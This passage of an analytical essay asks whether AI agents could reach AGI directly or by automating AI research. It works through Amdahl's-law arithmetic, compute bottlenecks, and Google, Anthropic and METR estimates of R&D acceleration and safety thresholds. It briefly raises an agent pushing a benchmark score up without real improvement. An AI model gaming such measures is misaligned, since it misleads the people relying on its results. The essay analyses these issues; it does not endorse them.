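That warning now looks somewhat too strong, since the newest agents can complete some tasks that take people about a working week. But METR's tasks are self-contained, so an agent doesn't need to remember what happened at a firm last year. Some aids also turn out to be unnecessary. Brockman reportedly said that Astra performed worse when given written guidance OpenAI had prepared earlier in 2026 on how the company does things. Astra found better methods by itself. OpenAI couldn't have learned this from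 the finished work alone and had to compare Astra's performance with and without the guidance.

Conversely, a test of abilities may miss what a job requires. Psychologists can use short tests to predict how people will do at work partly because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. An adult who can plan a trip to three cities can probably also remember to pay the rent. GPT-5 got full marks for planning in 2025, yet the AI that ran a shop in San Francisco the next year reportedly fell behind on its rent. The shop may have used a different model, but the case shows why we can't assume that a machine's abilities are correlated in the way that people's are.

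Knowing when to ask a question is another example. OpenAI asked two models to make a website for someone changing careers. The earlier model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into, according to Huxiu. This was OpenAI's own demonstration, so it doesn't establish how often Astra asks. Knowing when to ask matters a great deal in delegated work, but none of the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* covers it directly. DeepMind's category of metacognition comes closer. Burnell and colleagues also say researchers should separately study what a system tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks, because ability tests measure only what it can do.

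They regard the two kinds of test as complementary. Tests of abilities can help explain why a system failed and how to improve it, while tests on real work can predict its economic effects and help a firm decide whether to use it. This seems right. If an agent kept mishandling late payments, its score on a bookkeeping benchmark wouldn't show whether it had forgotten the firm's rule or never understood it, but separate tests of memory and reasoning might.

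### Are people disagreeing about facts or words?

Agüera y Arcas and Hendrycks could agree on everything Astra did in a year and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because Agüera y Arcas's definition requires only generality and Hendrycks's also requires proficiency. Brockman and Marcus disagree about facts as well as definitions. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks, and a record of its work on such tasks could prove either of them wrong.

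Much of the dispute over terminology is about which humans a machine has to match. Hendrycks and colleagues choose a well-educated adult who has mastered all ten abilities, DeepMind's framework uses a sample of adults with a secondary education, and *Levels of AGI* compares systems with people skilled at the task. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work. A machine could pass one of these comparisons and fail another, even if both were applied correctly.

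People who define AGI differently can go on disagreeing whatever the facts are, so their disagreement doesn't prove that AGI hasn't arrived. Huxiu argues that it does, because the argument would be over if a system had really crossed the threshold. There would be much less to argue about if a system passed every test in the table. According to 吴, Andrej Karpathy suggests that there may never be a clear turning point, because the effects of AGI could blend into growth that is already under way.

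For now, Astra isn't AGI, or hasn't been shown to be, under Definition and most of the stricter standards. The verdicts might differ for a later agent that could do any office job for years by keeping excellent notes, while its weights never changed. That agent would satisfy Definition and could do well on a DeepMind profile, but if Hendrycks and colleagues disallowed the notes, it would score at most 90 out of 100 on their test.

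## Could agents lead to AGI by doing the research that builds it?

An agent that fails every strict test of AGI might still do enough AI research to help people build a system that passes. This would be an indirect form of Method. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good similarly argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. The indirect form of Method could start from less capable machines than Good's argument assumes, because agents that are good only at research might be enough.

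Agents would write code and run experiments, which would speed up research and lead to better models. Developers would turn those models into better agents, which would do more of the next round of research. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan et al.), an account of an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes two opposed views of this cycle. Some observers expect fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others see AI as a mundane extension of the software that researchers already use. Their predictions differ little at first, when agents are simply good tools. What happens later depends largely on how much of the research remains slow.

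### The arithmetic of a speed-up

Suppose a research project takes 50 working days. Agents do 40 days' worth of it, such as programming and analysing results, ten times faster. The remaining 10 days, which might be a training run, take as long as before. The project now takes 4 + 10 = 14 days, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. In general, if agents make a share $f$ of the work $k$ times faster, the whole speeds up by

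$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that agents speed up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* considers it very unlikely that AI progress, including the time experiments take, will go from 2 to as much as 100 times its normal speed within a few years, as one forecast predicts. By the formula, a hundredfold speed-up is possible only if the work agents can't speed up was less than 1% of the original total.

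The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. But if code becomes faster to write, they will write more of it and test ideas they would once have skipped. Progress may then speed up somewhat more than the formula predicts, but less than the output of code, because the extra ideas are probably worse on average. A post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where other work is a strict bottleneck. If that work takes half of everyone's time, even instant coding can at most double the amount of useful code.

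### What could stay slow

Computing power is the most obvious bottleneck. If ten agents each run an experiment on a thousand chips at the same time, they need ten thousand chips. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* ("AI has begun to 'improve itself': are we really finished?", 2026) points out that a large training run takes months and new data centres take years. Small experiments need fewer chips, but methods that work on small models often fail on large ones. Forethought, a research organisation, examines a way around the chip shortage, in which AI finds better training methods and network designs that get more from existing hardware. Such progress wouldn't have to wait for chip factories, though researchers would still need chips to test each improvement.

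Choosing which ideas to test well saves computing power. Suppose one in ten of an experienced researcher's ideas works, compared with one in a hundred of an agent's. On average, the agent needs 100 experiments to find a good idea and the researcher needs 10. The agent can make up for poor judgement by trying more ideas if each experiment costs a few dollars, but not if each one requires training a large model for a month.

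Somebody also has to check the results. Timing a training run shows whether a change makes it faster, but testing whether a new design makes models better at learning on the job might take months. People may also want to approve important decisions, and a law could require companies to wait. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 that Congress stop companies from using a newly trained breakthrough model to develop its successor for 60 to 90 days. The wait would be roughly as long as the eleven weeks between the releases of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

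Even a large speed-up need not keep growing. Suppose developers take six months to produce the first new generation of models, and each generation makes research 1.5 times faster than the last. If each generation also takes twice as much work as the one before, the intervals get longer by a factor of 2/1.5, to 8 months and then almost 11. If each takes only 1.2 times as much work, the intervals shrink by a factor of 0.8, to 4.8 months and then 3.8. Any number of generations would then fit into

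$$\frac{6}{1-0.8} = 30 \text{ months}$$

No real company could do this, because every training run takes some minimum time. But the example shows that acceleration depends on whether agents improve faster than research gets harder. Huxiu expects progress to speed up at first, then slow down as the easy discoveries run out.

### Google's figures

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" (research and development). AI had taken over some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

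AI nevertheless wrote over 75% of the lab's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Changes written mostly by AI rose from about 44% of all code changes in April to 91% in September. But only 11.9% of changes counted as fully autonomous, which Huxiu says means they needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The other 88.1% needed more guidance or a human contribution. That figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did, because a change that needed three short corrections counts the same as one that an engineer largely rewrote.

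These figures could be true even if there were no overall speed-up. If programming took 30% of a project's time, doing it instantly would make the project only 1.4 times faster, and people would still have to spend time guiding the agents. Google needs agents to shorten whatever step is delaying the next model more than it needs them to write more code.

In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two statements may be compatible, because if research is getting harder, AI could contribute a great deal while progress merely stays on trend. Things may also have changed since September, or Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting a product in an interview. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but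 this doesn't settle the matter, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic and METR have tried to measure how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The first attempts were weak. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the wording and the coarse questions. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Tools have improved enormously since then, but that doesn't make the surveys more reliable.

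*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much real research AI has automated. It proposes tracking the extent and effects of automation directly, including whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work.

METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is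 reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the same main figure, but METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where progress has been fastest.

The estimate is based largely on an index of benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's older models were better than their recorded scores, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

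METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress had doubled, AI alone would have increased it by about 80%, to 1.8 times the original rate. This fits reasonably well with the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, in which Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace attributable to AI. Anthropic also said that the model was far from replacing its researchers and engineers.

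The public disagreement is mostly about whether AI speeds up Anthropic's research by slightly more or slightly less than a factor of two. In a public document in August, Anthropic said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference matters for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Whether the speedup is 1.9 or 2.1 makes practically no difference to the question of whether agents can produce AGI.

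The more important question is whether AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress across the field by April 2026, but attributed it to reasoning models, which compute for longer before they answer. People invented those models largely without agents. METR also thinks that other factors contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so its 80% is a judgement that outsiders can't easily check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help Anthropic's competitors.

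OpenAI is harder to compare. Huxiu puts AI's share of code changes at between 80% and 90% at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's figures show that a share of code doesn't measure speed. Chief scientists and co-founders of all three companies, among others, have signed a statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Their view is well informed, but they have no experience of fully automated research to base it on.

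### Would a specialist in research be enough?

A research agent doesn't need to resemble a person much. It can write code and start experiments from the command line, so it seldom needs a mouse, and it doesn't have to understand a firm's invoices. Drexler's development service, which trains other AI services on request, would do AI research without behaving like a human employee. Even one of Nilsson's special-purpose machines might be able to invent the general system he wanted if its job was AI research.

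How much a specialist could speed up AI research depends on how much of that research resembles programming. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) asked researchers about tests of agents' engineering skill. Some participants described their jobs in ways that suggested agents able to pass such tests could automate half their working hours. By the formula, that could at most double the speed of research. Two participants doubted that the tests would be very informative, because research relies on harder and more open-ended tasks.

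METR's evaluations in 2026 found a similar division. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered. In September, METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on a restricted version of a popular contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and the model did very well. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

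Poor judgement about measures of success could be a serious weakness in an agent trying to build AGI, because researchers don't agree on how to measure AGI. An agent told to raise a benchmark score may produce a model that is excellent at the benchmark and little better at anything else. If agents mainly speed up progress on checkable tasks, they could widen the gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. People currently supply the missing judgement, so the agents don't have to be general, but research can go only as fast as people can decide what to try and whether it worked.

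So the indirect form of Method supports building good coding and research agents more than it supports building agents that act like people. The indirect form could also be true even if the direct form is false. If agents helped LeCun's company build a separate world model that turned out to be essential, they would have led to AGI through a design different from their own. But fast chips and good programming languages have also sped up AI research. To count as a route to AGI, agents would have to contribute much more than other tools do, and doubling the pace of research, though a large contribution, is probably not enough. It would cut ten years of research to five if the research were already heading towards AGI. If an essential idea were missing, agents would help much more by finding it than by doing the existing work faster.

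### Paying for the research

A weaker argument for Method is that companies can sell agents as workers and spend the money on developing AGI, even if the agents do no research themselves. The agents' work on real tasks could also provide data for training better agents.

Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which makes better models that bring in more revenue.

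Part of that acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45 to 222.5 over two years, so its annual growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold even though neither company's growth has sped up. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it earns most of the revenue.

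Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 144% the quarter before, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026). Revenue still reached $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and even at 47% a quarter it would grow 4.7-fold in a year. Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

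Products other than agents can also fund research. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and most of its income comes from advertising, but that doesn't make advertising a route to AGI. The argument favours agents only if they bring in more money for research than other products do, or provide something else that research needs.

Agents' work could provide useful training data. An agent that prepares accounts for thousands of firms could learn which of its corrections the owners accepted. Developers can't easily get this kind of feedback on open-ended work from an automatic check. But much of this experience never reaches the next model, because developers limit training on business customers' data by default.

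Customers can also draw a company away from AGI, as Amazon's may have done when it closed its AGI lab but kept Nova Act.
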